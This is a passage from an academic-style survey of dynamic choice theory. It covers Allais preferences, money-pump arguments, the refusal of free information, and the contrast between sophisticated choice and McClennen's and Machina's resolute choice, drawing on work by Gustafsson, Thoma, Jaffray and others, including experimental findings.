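The principle about luck is easier to resist because it makes the probability of meeting an exploiter irrelevant. The book says it does not aim to show that the preferences it condemns are likely to have bad effects. Someone who wants to know whether violating independence leads to large losses in practice still needs to know how often such offers arise. The fee in any one round is also limited, because the risk-weighted agent would rather refuse a fee above 0.0099 and end up with Q1.

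### Allais agents that the pump misses

Some agents make the Allais choices but are indifferent between ℓ and the million at the choice point, as happens when, for example, r(0.10) = 0.018, r(0.11) = 0.02, r(10/11) = 0.5 and r(0.99) = 0.9. The exploiter cannot count on such an agent to make the later exchange. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore gives another pump that uses both Allais pairs at once.

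In an example with the usual r(p) = p², a fair coin determines what the agent holds. On heads, the agent holds P2 and can exchange it for Q2 at a fee of 0.005. On tails, the agent holds Q1 and can exchange it for P1 at the same fee. After seeing the coin, the agent makes the exchange in either case, because exchanging has a value of 0.015 against 0.0121 for keeping P2, and 0.995 against 0.9901 for keeping Q1.

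Before the coin lands, however, making both exchanges gives the agent the same chances as making neither: 45% of nothing, 50% of $1 million and 5% of $5 million. The only difference is that the agent has paid 0.005. If an exploiter offers in advance to cancel the exchanges for 0.004, a sophisticated agent accepts.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, uses the same tree without the advance offer. Foresight doesn't help here, because the agent has no choice to make before the coin lands. The agent makes whichever exchange it is offered and ends up with a plan that gives the same prizes with the same probabilities, except that each prize is slightly smaller. Caution about risk does not justify preferring such a plan. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts a stronger dominance principle than the one the argument uses.

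### Exploitation and settling for less

The sophisticated agent that swaps in the bare Allais tree pays no fee. It ends up with Q1, which it ranked below P1 before the draw, but which has a higher average payout ($1.39 million against $1 million). By contrast, a sure million minus a fee is worse than a sure million whichever ticket is drawn, for anyone who likes money. An agent can suffer either loss without the other, and they do not seem equally bad.

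Both are irrational according to Gustafsson's 2020 argument, which uses the principle that an agent should never follow a plan if it prefers another plan that it could intentionally carry out. The agent already violates this principle in the bare Allais tree. *Money-Pump Arguments* uses the narrower principle of unexploitability, because if merely ending up with a less preferred sequence of choices were irrational, even an expected utility maximiser would be irrational in some infinite series of trades.

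The two standards can also rank the agents differently. The naive agent refuses to pay the 0.005 fee for removing the later choice and so escapes the pump, but it then swaps and ends up with 0.9901. The sophisticated agent pays the exploiter and ends up with 0.995, which is the better result by the ranking both agents had before the draw.

An exchange in 2026 concerned this distinction. *On The Independence Axiom* originally said that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps because they never form a plan that they will later abandon. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment that sophisticated choosers must sometimes settle for plans that look dominated in advance, which counts as being money-pumped on the usual definition. The post's author first narrowed the claim, saying only that sophisticated choosers can't be exploited through a series of trades that they accept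 one by one. A note added to the post then withdrew the immunity claim and said that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

The withdrawal was correct, but the agent's settling for a worse plan is not enough to show this, because an agent that swaps in the bare tree ends up with a worse plan without paying anything. It can be money-pumped only when someone can charge it for protection from its later choice.

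### Refusing free information

Free information, like an extra option, can harm this agent. It never harms an expected utility maximiser, as I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 book to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

Suppose the agent has to choose an act a without knowing which hypothesis h is true, and u(a, h) is the utility of the result. Before choosing, it can make a free observation with possible results e. Choosing without looking is worth

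max over a of Σₕ P(h) u(a, h).

If the agent looks first, it will choose the best act for each result, so looking is worth

Σₑ P(e) × [max over a of Σₕ P(h | e) u(a, h)].

The value of not looking can also be written as a sum over results, since P(h) is the sum of P(e)P(h | e) over all e. The only difference is then that an agent that does not look must use the same act for every result, while an agent that looks can choose a different act for each. The agent that looks can still choose the same act every time, so looking is worth at least as much as not looking, and strictly more unless some single act is best whatever the result.

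In Hosiasson's paper, a photographer must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take photos that will work only in fine weather. Suppose the trip is worth 10 in fine weather and −6 in rain, staying at home is worth 0, and the chance of rain is one half. Without a forecast, the photographer goes, for an expected value of 2. With a free and perfect forecast, the photographer goes only if it will be fine, for an expected value of 5.

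The theorem assumes that the agent updates its probabilities on what it observes, expects to choose the best act afterwards, and has the same acts and utilities whether or not it looks. People often have good reason to refuse information when these conditions fail. For example, someone might refuse a cancer test because a positive result would prevent them from buying medical insurance.

*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) showed that an agent that violates independence will sometimes refuse free information even when the conditions hold. In the Allais case, the agent must choose between P1 and Q1, and can first learn whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it doesn't find out, it chooses P1, which scores 1. If it learns that its ticket is one of the first eleven, it will choose Q1's prize ℓ, and if it learns that its ticket is not, the two options pay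 the same. Finding out is therefore equivalent to choosing Q1, which scores 0.9901, so the agent refuses the information and would even pay to avoid it.

Good's proof fails here because the risk-weighted score of a policy is not an average of its scores after each result, so choosing the best act for each result does not guarantee the best policy. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities chooses Q1 either way, so the information has zero value for it.

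Wakker avoids assuming dynamic consistency because that would make the argument circular. The agent only has to foresee its later choice and be unable to prevent it; it doesn't have to approve of it. Conversely, given the other axioms, an agent that never refuses free information must satisfy independence.

Sobel (1989) pointed out in a reply the following year, *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, that the result depends on one chance event settling both mixtures. Suppose instead that each mixture has its own coin and yields the common prize C if that coin lands heads, and that the agent likes C better than A or B. If the agent sees both coins before choosing, it can choose a mixture whose coin landed heads, which raises its chance of getting C from 1/2 to 3/4, so it may well want to look. Every agent that violates independence therefore refuses free information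 in some possible choice, but it need not dislike information in general.

David Kelsey, commenting alongside Sobel, asked whether refusing information is irrational. Someone who may carry a gene that causes death at around 40 might refuse a test to avoid living with the knowledge that they will die young, even if the result would not change what they could do. Wakker answered that the person's utilities seem to change with the result, so the dread belongs in the description of the outcomes. That answer is fair for the gene, but it does not help the risk-weighted agent, which has nothing to dread in learning that its ticket is low. The agent regards ℓ as good news and avoids the information only because of what it will do after learning it.

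Agents that keep separability and give up reduction can have a related aversion to having their uncertainty resolved gradually. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger 2010) links the preference for resolving all uncertainty at once to Allais-type choices.

### Consistent planning

The theory of consistent planning is the fullest defence of living with these costs. Robert Strotz introduced the idea in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. Such a person, in his words, chooses "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". This is sophisticated choice with a tie-breaking rule. If the agent will later be indifferent between two acts, it takes the one that looked better when it made the plan.

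Economists usually interpret consistent planning as a game between the successive selves of one person. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, argues that this departs greatly from treating the individual as a single agent and leaves unclear what it means for one agent to plan consistently. We also cannot directly observe an agent's beliefs about its own future choices. Siniscalchi addresses these problems by describing the agent by a single ranking of whole decision trees, which the agent holds at the start.

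The Allais tree can be offered in three versions: the agent can only keep the million, can only swap, or can do either. The risk-weighted agent prefers "keep only" to "swap only", valuing them at 1 and 0.9901. If it is sophisticated, it is also indifferent between "swap only" and the free choice, so the added option to keep the million is worth nothing to it, even though it would like to be forced to keep it. The only sensible explanation is that it expects to swap if given the choice. An observer can infer this from these preferences without asking about future selves, and Siniscalchi turns the pattern into an axiom of sophistication.

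We can also use the method to measure later preferences, by replacing the million at the choice point with a sure prize of some other utility and asking the agent at the start how it ranks the resulting trees. The agent ranks the tree with both options the same as the tree with ℓ alone if the prize's utility is below 1.653, and the same as the tree with the prize alone if it is above 1.653. This shows that ℓ will have a utility of 1.653 for the agent after the draw. Siniscalchi proves that, under suitable axioms, an agent's initial ranking of trees determines its later preferences in this way.

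The theory keeps separability and gives up dynamic consistency. It works for many rules of choice and methods of updating, and it does not require reduction. Ties need a separate axiom because, if the sophistication axiom also covered them, it would bring back a form of Savage's sure-thing principle in virtually all the standard models. That principle is the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities.

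Consistent planning also makes the refusal of free information look less paradoxical. The agent compares a tree that lets it learn about its ticket and respond to what it learns with one that does not. If it had to keep the million whatever it learned, its score would stay at 1, so the information alone does no harm. The agent refuses the information to limit its later options, much as it would pay to remove the swap.

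This is a good answer to the charge that a sophisticated agent's behaviour is incoherent, because the agent has one stable ranking of trees from which an observer can predict its choices. But the agent still pays Gustafsson's exploiter, because it ranks "a million minus 0.005" above "a million, with the option to swap after a low ticket". Someone who already thinks such a payment reveals irrational preferences will not change their mind on learning that it follows from axioms. Consistent planning is more convincing as advice to an agent that has these preferences and cannot bind itself than as a defence of having them.

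### The axioms a re-deciding agent can keep

The risk-weighted agent can re-decide at each step without giving up completeness, transitivity or continuity. An agent that keeps all three might try to avoid the money pump by violating independence more mildly, so that adding a common part to both options can turn a preference into indifference but never reverse it.

*Money-Pump Arguments* shows that this does not work. Suppose the agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. Some slightly worse version of A, A⁻, is still better than B. By dominance, the mixture with A is better than the mixture with A⁻, so by transitivity the mixture with B is also better than the mixture with A⁻. The agent therefore prefers A⁻ to B but has the opposite preference between the mixtures, and the exploiter can use A⁻ in place of A.

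A re-deciding agent that keeps the other three axioms and respects dominance must therefore satisfy independence in full or accept that some possible series of offers will make it pay. How much it pays depends on its preferences and the trees it faces. If r(p) = p^1.1 instead of p², the agent scores Q1 at 1.068 before the draw and ℓ at 1.801 after it, so it swaps as planned and the Allais tree costs it nothing. It still violates independence, but an exploiter would need a different tree and might collect only a very small fee.

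## Resolute choice

An agent that violates independence can avoid these problems and keep its preferences if it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, a year after Machina proposed a closely related theory. Both theories keep dynamic consistency and give up separability. The main dispute is whether a rational agent would stick to its plan when, considering only what can still happen, it would rather do something else.

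### Following the plan and counting risks already borne

McClennen's resolute agent follows three steps:

1. Before anything happens, list every available plan, work out the lottery each one produces, and pick the best.
2. Resolve to follow that plan.
3. At each later choice point, do what the plan specifies instead of ranking the options afresh.

In the first Allais tree, the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² resolves to keep the million. It keeps it even after drawing a low ticket, when it would swap if it considered only the outcomes still possible. In the second tree, where tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, it resolves to swap and does so. It therefore makes the same Allais choices in stages as in a single draw.

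The agent declines some options that remain open to it, with no rope or contract to stop it from taking them. This can take a lot of resolve when tastes change, as in an example of Hammond's that Lotito uses to compare the theories. Someone's first choice is to take an addictive drug for a while and stop before it does harm, their second is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. Once they start, they will prefer to carry on. A naive chooser becomes an addict, a sophisticated chooser never starts, and a resolute chooser starts and then stops in time. The Allais tree requires less resolve because the agent's tastes stay the same throughout.

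Machina reaches the same behaviour with a formula. Suppose the agent had a probability p of reaching its choice point and would otherwise have received the lottery C. If V is its score for whole lotteries, then at the choice point it scores an option A as

V(pA + (1 − p)C),

even though C can no longer happen. After a low ticket in the first Allais tree, keeping therefore scores 1 and swapping scores 0.9901, exactly as before the draw. In the second tree the scores are 0.0121 and 0.02. Plan and act agree for any V, because the agent compares the same whole lotteries both times.

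The two theories describe the agent's state of mind differently. McClennen's agent would rather have ℓ but overrides that preference, whereas Machina's agent prefers the million, given the risk it has run.

Both agents do at least as well as the sophisticated chooser on the offers described earlier. The scores again measure each agent's prospects before the draw.

| Offers | Sophisticated agent | Resolute agent |
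|---|---|---|
| None | Swaps after a low ticket: 0.9901 | Keeps: 1 |
| Remove the later choice for 0.005 | Pays: 0.995 | Refuses, then keeps: 1 |
| Exchange Q1 for P1 at 0.005, then the million for ℓ at 0.1 | Refuses the first: 0.9901 | Accepts the first, refuses the second: 0.995 |

In the last row, the resolute agent pays once, for an exchange it wanted and does not undo. It also has no reason to avoid free information. It keeps the million even if it finds out its ticket is low, so looking leaves its score at 1.

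Machina's formula has a gap that McClennen's procedure does not. To use it, the agent must know what it would have done on the branches it did not reach. Suppose a fair coin leads to one of two identical choice points. At each, the agent can take a sure prize with utility 1, or a ticket with a 75% chance of utility 2 and otherwise nothing. The risk-weighted agent scores the possible plans as follows:

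- Taking the sure prize at both points scores 1.
- Taking the ticket at both points scores 0.75² × 2 = 1.125.
- Taking one of each scores 0.875² + 0.375² = 0.906.

If the agent assumes that it would have taken the sure prize after tails, it will take the sure prize after heads, and vice versa. Its choices can therefore satisfy the formula at both points and still produce the plan that scores 1 instead of 1.125. A best plan always satisfies the formula, but following the formula may not lead the agent to one. McClennen's agent compares whole plans at the start and takes the ticket both times.

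Both theories also depend on where the tree begins. If the tree begins after the draw, it contains only a choice between the million and ℓ, and the same agent swaps. An observer who sees that choice but does not know what the agent has already risked cannot predict whether the agent will swap.

### Why backward solution fails, and what Jaffray put in its place

An expected utility maximiser can solve a decision tree by working backwards from its ends, one choice point at a time. A resolute agent who doesn't maximise expected utility cannot, because the best act at one point may depend on what happens on branches that do not pass through it. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The following version adds dollar amounts.

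An agent that dislikes unknown probabilities treats a bet on black as if its chance were 1/4, and does the same for yellow. It can bet in either of two ways:

- *Wait.* A fair coin lands before the draw. After heads, the agent chooses between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black, with a sure $2 added to the bet on black. After tails, it chooses between red and yellow, with the $2 added to yellow.
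- *Bet now.* The agent receives a sure $1, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.

Once the coin has landed, the agent values red at $33.33 and the alternative at $27, so waiting is worth $33.33 when the problem is solved backward. Betting now is worth $34.33, because the chance of winning is exactly one third whatever the mix of black and yellow. The agent therefore bets now. But if it had waited and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, it would have won in the same cases and received $1 more every time.

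A resolute agent values that plan at $35.33 and follows it. But suppose that the bet on yellow after tails becomes another bet on black, and that betting now pays nothing. Betting on black both times has an unknown chance of winning, so the best plan is probably to bet on red after heads. The agent has the same options after heads as before, but the right choice has changed because of what it would have been offered after tails. No procedure that makes the choice after heads without considering the offer after tails can get both cases right.

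The obvious alternative is to compare every plan at the start, but the number of plans grows quickly with the number of choice points. With 30 choice points on separate branches and two options at each, there are over a billion plans, while working backward takes 30 comparisons. Jaffray also doubts that people can always follow a plan they no longer consider best.

In his solution, he treats the agent at each choice point as a separate self and asks how far these selves might cooperate. He gives two reasons to expect some cooperation. The selves share many interests, and they cannot hide their intentions from each other. Their main common goal is to avoid dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case.

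In the weakest form of cooperation, each self rules out any act that belongs to no undominated plan. The agent can find many undominated plans with little computation. It assigns positive weights to the possible results of chance, uses ordinary backward solution to find the plan with the highest weighted sum of payoffs, and repeats this with other weights. It then keeps only the branches that belong to these plans and makes a sophisticated choice among them.

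This protects the agent from money pumps and from paying to avoid information. The agent can still end up with a dominated plan, because the selves may combine an act from one undominated plan with an act from another. Jaffray's stronger procedure therefore works backwards with whole continuations, each tied to the weights that produced it, so that any plan that reaches the start of the tree is undominated.

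He also describes limited cooperation, in which each self accepts a continuation only if it scores no more than a fixed amount below the best one available. This seems more realistic, but it can fail because every undominated plan may require some self to accept a larger shortfall.

These procedures are weaker than McClennen's theory. In the Allais tree where the agent can pay 0.005 to remove the later choice, refusing to pay and keeping the million dominates paying. The weakest form of cooperation rules out paying but permits both keeping and swapping, so the agent refuses to pay and then swaps, as the naive agent does. To keep the million under limited cooperation, the later self would have to accept a loss of 0.653 by its own scoring for a gain of 0.0099 by the initial scoring.

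### Why a resolute agent cannot suffer a sure loss

Resolute agents have a guarantee that does not depend on the independence axiom. Suppose the tree is finite and the agent knows all of it. A state is a complete list of how every chance event would turn out, so a plan and a state together determine one path through the tree, and therefore one outcome. Suppose also that the agent ranks one plan above another if the first gives a better outcome in every state.

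The agent picks a plan that no other available plan outranks, and carries it out. If another available plan would have given a better outcome in every state, the agent would have ranked it above the chosen plan, and so would not have chosen as it did. Therefore no available plan would have given a better outcome in every state than the chosen one.

If the agent can refuse every offer, then refusing them all is one of the plans it considered, so no series of offers in the tree can leave it worse off in every state than refusing everything would have. This holds for the risk-weighted rule, because raising the outcome in every state always raises the score.

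The proof assumes that the agent foresees every offer in the tree. Suppose the agent pays 0.005 to exchange Q1 for P1 without knowing that, after a low ticket, the trader will also offer ℓ in exchange for the million, at a fee of 0.1. The agent's plan doesn't cover this second offer. If the agent treats it as the start of a new tree, the agent accepts and loses both fees, like the naive agent.

Machina's formula does better here. If the agent includes the 89 tickets it did not draw, accepting scores 0.982 and declining scores 0.995, so it declines. This is a good reason to prefer the formula to a list of resolutions, although the agent has to remember its past risks to apply it. A defender of McClennen could reply that the trader succeeded only by knowing more than the agent did, and that *Money-Pump Arguments* does not count this as a sign of irrationality.

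The tree must also be finite, since an infinite one may have no best plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an endless series of offers that each give the agent more money. The agent can stop at any time, but if it accepts every offer, it has to return everything and pay a penalty. Stopping one offer later is always better, so the agent has no best plan to resolve on.

Finally, the states and their probabilities must not depend on the plan. If someone predicts the agent's plan and acts on the prediction, comparing plans state by state can be misleading.

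### Acting against a preference or changing it

*Money-Pump Arguments* contains the most detailed case against resolute choice. It argues that the approach loses its plausibility once we spell out what adopting a plan does to the agent, and it examines six possible accounts of that effect. The accounts differ in how they describe the agent in the Allais tree who has drawn a low ticket and keeps the million.

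- *It acts against its preference.* The agent prefers ℓ and takes the million anyway. The book replies that the preference already reflects everything the agent cares about, so it is irrational to act against it. Someone might defend the agent by saying that following the plan is better than never having adopted it. But the alternative is now ℓ, which the agent prefers to following the plan.
- *It has changed its preference.* When it adopted the plan, the agent came to prefer the million. The book answers that if an agent has to replace its preferences to escape exploitation, the original preferences still look irrational.
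- *It can no longer deviate.* Adopting the plan removed the option to swap. This seems false of ordinary plans, which people are able to break.
- *It has a second-order preference for steadfastness.* The agent still prefers ℓ, but a higher-level preference for keeping to its plans wins. The book objects that any such preference belongs in the agent's overall ranking, and the axioms apply to that ranking.
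- *It cares whether it keeps to its plan.* The options are really "the million, as planned" and "ℓ, against the plan", and the agent prefers the former. The book replies that a past decision is not in itself a reason to do anything. Once the reasons for adopting the plan have gone, caring about the plan is like caring about a sunk cost.
- *It follows the plan unless it prefers not to.* This does not help in the Allais tree, where the agent does prefer to swap. It matters only when the agent has no preference either way, as it may if its preferences are incomplete.

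Thornley, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, summarises the case as a dilemma. A resolute agent either acts against the preferences it has at the moment of choice, which seems irrational, or changes them, which does not defend the preferences it started with.

*Money-Pump Arguments* also objects to accounts on which the agent changes its preferences or removes its own options. Either change would be an option at the start of the tree that the original tree did not include, and it could have a price. In the Allais tree, being sure to keep the million is worth at most 0.0099 to the agent. If changing its preferences cost 0.006, the agent would do better to pay the exploiter 0.005 to go away.

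A defender can say that an agent able to form firm intentions has this option whenever it faces the tree, and gives up nothing to have it. This describes some possible agents, but it makes the defence depend on the agent's abilities, which conflicts with the book's principle about luck. Someone who rejects that principle can accept that resoluteness protects only the agents that have it.

*On The Independence Axiom* answers the dilemma differently, by denying that the agent ever prefers to deviate. On this view, the agent's preferences have always been about the whole course of events, and the same act is best by those preferences at every point. The agent seems to act against its preferences only to an observer who assumes that its real preferences are the ones it would have if the choice point were all there was.

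This is Machina's position, and it avoids the dilemma. A critic can say that the agent prefers ℓ after a low ticket only by ignoring the tickets the agent did not draw, which the agent regards as relevant. The dilemma is therefore no independent objection to someone who already rejects separability. It is a stronger objection to McClennen's own account, in which the agent admits that it would rather swap.

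However, the reply requires the agent to care, after the draw, about having been certain of a million before it, which is unusual because nothing the agent does now can affect the other tickets. *Money-Pump Arguments* would regard this as another sunk cost. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, because they disagree about whether an agent can care about a risk that is over.

### What preferences between lotteries are for

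Johanna Thoma tries to settle this disagreement by asking which of an agent's attitudes define its ends. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), she describes an Allais agent called Frieda who prefers the sure million at the choice point. Frieda's plan therefore fails in the second tree, where she would like to commit to ℓ in advance.

Thoma considers three views about Frieda's ends.

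If her end is to have the best lottery still open to her, she should take the million when the time comes. Abandoning her earlier plan is not a failure, because the plan served ends she no longer has.

If she aims to do well by her preferences over the lotteries available at the start, she should stick to ℓ. She then has no reason to judge each act only by what can still happen.

Hammond's argument needs both dynamic consistency and separability, but each of these views supports only one. If Frieda has both kinds of end, she may have to compromise between them, but that does not show that she should change her preferences to remove the conflict.

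Both views also have the awkward consequence that, if preferences between lotteries can be ends in themselves, rationality cannot even require an agent to prefer a lottery that is better whatever happens. Someone who loves certainty enough might choose a sure prize over a gamble in which every prize is larger. In Thoma's example, someone flips a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy. They could add free candy to the prize if the friend on the left wins, but might refuse because that would give the friends unequal chances.

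To rule this out, Thoma considers a third view, on which only attitudes to outcomes define an agent's ends, and lotteries are means to those outcomes. On this view, an agent who ends up with a worse outcome whatever happens has clearly failed. Frieda fails in this way if she pays a small fee to bind herself to ℓ, since she could have taken ℓ for free.

But this view also leaves an agent free to choose between many lotteries. Thoma imagines a Cookie Monster that wants only cookies and likes them all equally. Its desire for cookies does not settle whether it should give up 40 of them for a coin flip that may win it 100, so either choice seems rational. Giving up 99 for the same coin flip would normally be too extreme.

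If both options are acceptable means to the agent's ends, choosing the one it happens to like less is not a failure. Frieda may therefore take ℓ at the choice point although she prefers the million, and she does not need to pay for a commitment. This answers the claim that acting against a present preference is always irrational. Thoma contrasts Frieda with someone facing temptation under certainty, whose preferences between outcomes have changed. That person would act against their present ends by sticking to the plan.

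Thoma's argument shows that resolute agents are not irrational, but it gives an agent no reason to prefer McClennen's procedure to other ways of avoiding dominated plans. Frieda, for example, would also avoid a sure loss by refusing to bind herself and then taking the million, which is the kind of behaviour that Jaffray's weakest form of cooperation produces.

Thoma (2017) argues in her earlier dissertation, *Advice for the Steady*, that agents have a reason to satisfy independence if they want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. A resolute Allais agent lacks this stability, since it keeps the million in one tree and swaps it in the other even though its remaining options are the same in both. Whether that is a drawback depends on what the agent wants, so independence is a requirement for some agents but not all.

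In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson note that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice, and argue that even a sophisticated agent can reasonably violate independence if it values chances themselves. Such an agent might, for example, regard a half chance of a good as worth more than half as much as the good itself. They develop the idea mainly for fairness and unknown probabilities. Thoma objects that if chances have value of their own, rationality does not guarantee that a larger chance of something good is worth more than a smaller one.

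### Must planning and doing agree?

The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues for the independence axiom using a principle about problems with only one real choice. Deciding in advance what to do if the choice arises should give the same answer as deciding when it does arise. For example, "What should I do if it rains?" and "It is raining, so what should I do?" seem to be the same question. According to Weatherson, the principle implies that Buchak's function r must be r(p) = p, which turns her rule into expected utility.

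A short calculation shows why. Suppose r is continuous and increasing, and the agent reaches the choice point with probability p. There, it can choose a ticket that pays a prize of utility 1 with probability q and otherwise pays nothing, or a sure prize of utility r(q). The risk-weighted agent is indifferent between the two at the choice point. If its preferences between plans match its preferences at the choice point, it must also be indifferent between planning to take the ticket and planning to take the sure prize.

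1. If the rest of the tree pays nothing, planning on the sure prize scores r(p)r(q) and planning on the ticket scores r(pq). These are equal for all p and q only if r is a power function, r(p) = pᵏ.
2. If the rest of the tree pays the same sure prize, planning on that prize scores qᵏ. Planning on the ticket scores [1 − p(1 − q)]ᵏqᵏ + (pq)ᵏ(1 − qᵏ). When p is small, the ticket scores less if k is above 1 and more if k is below 1. The two plans are equal for all p and q only if k = 1.

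The function r(p) = p² satisfies step 1 and fails step 2, which fits its behaviour in the two Allais trees.

A resolute agent can accept the principle as stated, because it does exactly what it planned to do. For this agent, the calculation goes wrong at the start, by assuming that the agent judges the ticket and the sure prize at the choice point as if nothing else had been at stake. The resolute agent thinks that the later choice, like the plan, concerns the whole gamble. Separability is therefore part of the principle as Weatherson uses it, although this is easy to overlook when the question is about rain.

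Restricting the principle to problems with one choice does not weaken it much either, because both trees in the proof of independence contain only one choice. Weatherson accepts that violating the principle leads to no sure loss, so he objects instead that the resolute agent's two answers do not fit together.

### Is maximising long-run growth a form of resolute choice?

*On The Independence Axiom* presents an agent from ergodicity economics as a natural example of resolute choice. The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators developed this programme, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth of its wealth along a single path through time. The post argues that such an agent evaluates its whole path, carries out the best strategy without re-evaluating it, and violates independence without being exploitable.

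Consider a repeated bet that raises wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%, with equal chances. Average wealth grows by 5% a round. But if xᵢ is the factor by which wealth changes in round i, wealth after n rounds is W₀ × x₁ × … × xₙ, and its growth rate per round is

(1/n) ln(Wₙ/W₀) = (1/n)(ln x₁ + … + ln xₙ).

By the law of large numbers, the average of ln x approaches its expected value, 0.5 ln 1.5 + 0.5 ln 0.6 = −0.053. Someone who keeps staking everything will almost certainly lose nearly all of it. The agent should stake only the fraction that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth. This is called the Kelly criterion.

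Several commenters replied that an expected utility maximiser with utility ln W would do the same, which is true for bets that multiply wealth. Such an agent satisfies independence and can re-decide at every step without abandoning its plan. A growth maximiser that sticks to its strategy has therefore shown only that it is dynamically consistent, as expected utility maximisers are. To show that growth maximisers are resolute in McClennen's sense, the post would need to give a decision tree in which an agent that re-decided would depart from the plan.

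The post's author replied that the two agents differ when bets add to wealth instead of multiplying it. In that case, maximising growth means maximising expected wealth. For example, suppose someone with $1,000 is offered an even chance of winning $600 or losing $400. The expected gain is $100, so an agent maximising additive growth accepts. The expected change in log wealth is 0.5 ln 1.6 + 0.5 ln 0.6 = −0.020, so an agent with logarithmic utility refuses. A commenter pointed out that the difference disappears for small stakes. If the bet is to win $6 or lose $4, both agents accept.

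So growth maximisation differs from logarithmic utility, but this alone does not violate independence. If outcomes are just amounts of final wealth, the agent ranks the same two lotteries differently in different environments, so it has no single ranking to which the axiom could apply. If outcomes also include the environment, the agent maximises expected utility within each environment. Another commenter thought the theory instead violates completeness, since no single transformation of wealth suits both kinds of bet. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, sets out the axioms that a growth maximiser's preferences must satisfy, so that economists can see where the approach departs from standard models.

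The author's best argument uses a mixture of environments. Suppose a coin flip leads either to a common process C or to a choice between two gambles, A and B. If C is multiplicative, the author says, the whole process counts as multiplicative, and the agent may prefer A. If C is additive, the agent may prefer B. Such a switch would violate independence.

An agent that cares about growth seems to have no reason to choose this way. Suppose the coin has led to the choice, and wealth will then follow an additive process. The growth rate along this path does not depend on what C would have been. If the agent follows the multiplicative rule because of C, it lowers its growth on this path and gains nothing on the paths where C occurs. Choosing the best act for the process it faces is at least as good on every path and better on some. So the goal of long-run growth supports separability in this case,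 which makes growth maximisation a poor example of resolute choice.

People seem to adjust their risk-taking to the way their wealth changes. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, gave participants bets under different wealth dynamics, updated their wealth after every trial, and estimated a separate utility function for each condition. They found strong evidence that people took different risks in different conditions, in a way consistent with maximising long-run growth. This counts against a single fixed utility function for money, but it does not show that people stick to plans they would otherwise abandon, since participants who judged every bet afresh could behave the same way.

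### What people do in staged choices

Experiments on resoluteness have to separate what people plan from what they do. Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden did this in 1998, using the scaled-down variant of the Allais choices described earlier. Each subject made a single decision for real money. Some had to commit before an initial risk resolved, while others chose only after the same risk had resolved in their favour. The prizes and probabilities were the same, so resolute agents would choose alike in both groups, but the two groups chose differently. This was the clearest failure among the principles of choice the experiment tested, and it suggests that many people do not treat a later choice as part of the original gamble.

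Because each subject made only one decision, the experiment could not show who was naive, sophisticated or resolute. In 2009, John Hey and Gianna Lotito therefore observed both how subjects valued decision trees and what they chose in them. Both are needed in the Allais tree. A naive agent and a resolute agent would each value the tree at 1, since both expect to keep the million, while a sophisticated agent would value it at 0.9901. After a low ticket, only the resolute agent would keep the million.

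Hey and Lotito found that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and that very few were sophisticated, even though most decision theorists recommend the sophisticated approach. Jaffray doubted whether people can follow a plan they no longer consider best. The result partly answers him, because a substantial share of subjects behaved as if they could, but the temptation to deviate in the laboratory was mild compared with an addict's.

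## Weaker forms of independence and the preference for randomising

A resolute agent can let its choice depend on any risk it has run, which is more freedom than it needs to make the Allais choices. In a large tree, it may also have to compare every plan. Gul and Lantto's weaker principle, weak separability, keeps part of separability. If the agent's favourite lottery at the start is still available at a later choice point, and every other option there was also available at the start, the favourite should remain acceptable. Weak separability leads to betweenness, which allows the Allais choices but rules out any strict preference for randomising. But some agents, such as a parent with one treat and two children, seem to have good reasons to randomise.

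### Straight lines that are not parallel

Betweenness requires an agent that is indifferent between lotteries A and B to be indifferent between A and any mixture of the two. This follows from independence, which requires the agent to remain indifferent when A and B are each mixed with A in the same proportion. Mixing A with A gives A, and mixing B with A gives a mixture of the two.

A triangle diagram shows how much weaker betweenness is than independence. Each point is a lottery over nothing, $1 million and $5 million, with the chance of nothing on the horizontal axis and the chance of $5 million on the vertical axis. A sure $1 million is at the corner where both chances are zero. An indifference curve joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good. For an expected utility maximiser, these curves are parallel straight lines. Under betweenness they are still straight, because a mixture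 of two equally good lotteries is as good as either and lies on the line between them, but they can have different slopes.

Moving from P1 to Q1, or from P2 to Q2, adds one percentage point to the chance of winning nothing and ten to the chance of winning $5 million, so each move has a slope of 10. The agent therefore makes the Allais choices if its indifference line is steeper than 10 at P1 and flatter than 10 at P2, which is impossible if the lines are parallel.

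Weighted utility theory, which the economist Soo Hong Chew helped to develop, allows such lines. It gives each outcome a weight w as well as a utility, and scores a lottery as

V = [w(x₁)p₁u(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)pₙu(xₙ)] / [w(x₁)p₁ + … + w(xₙ)pₙ].

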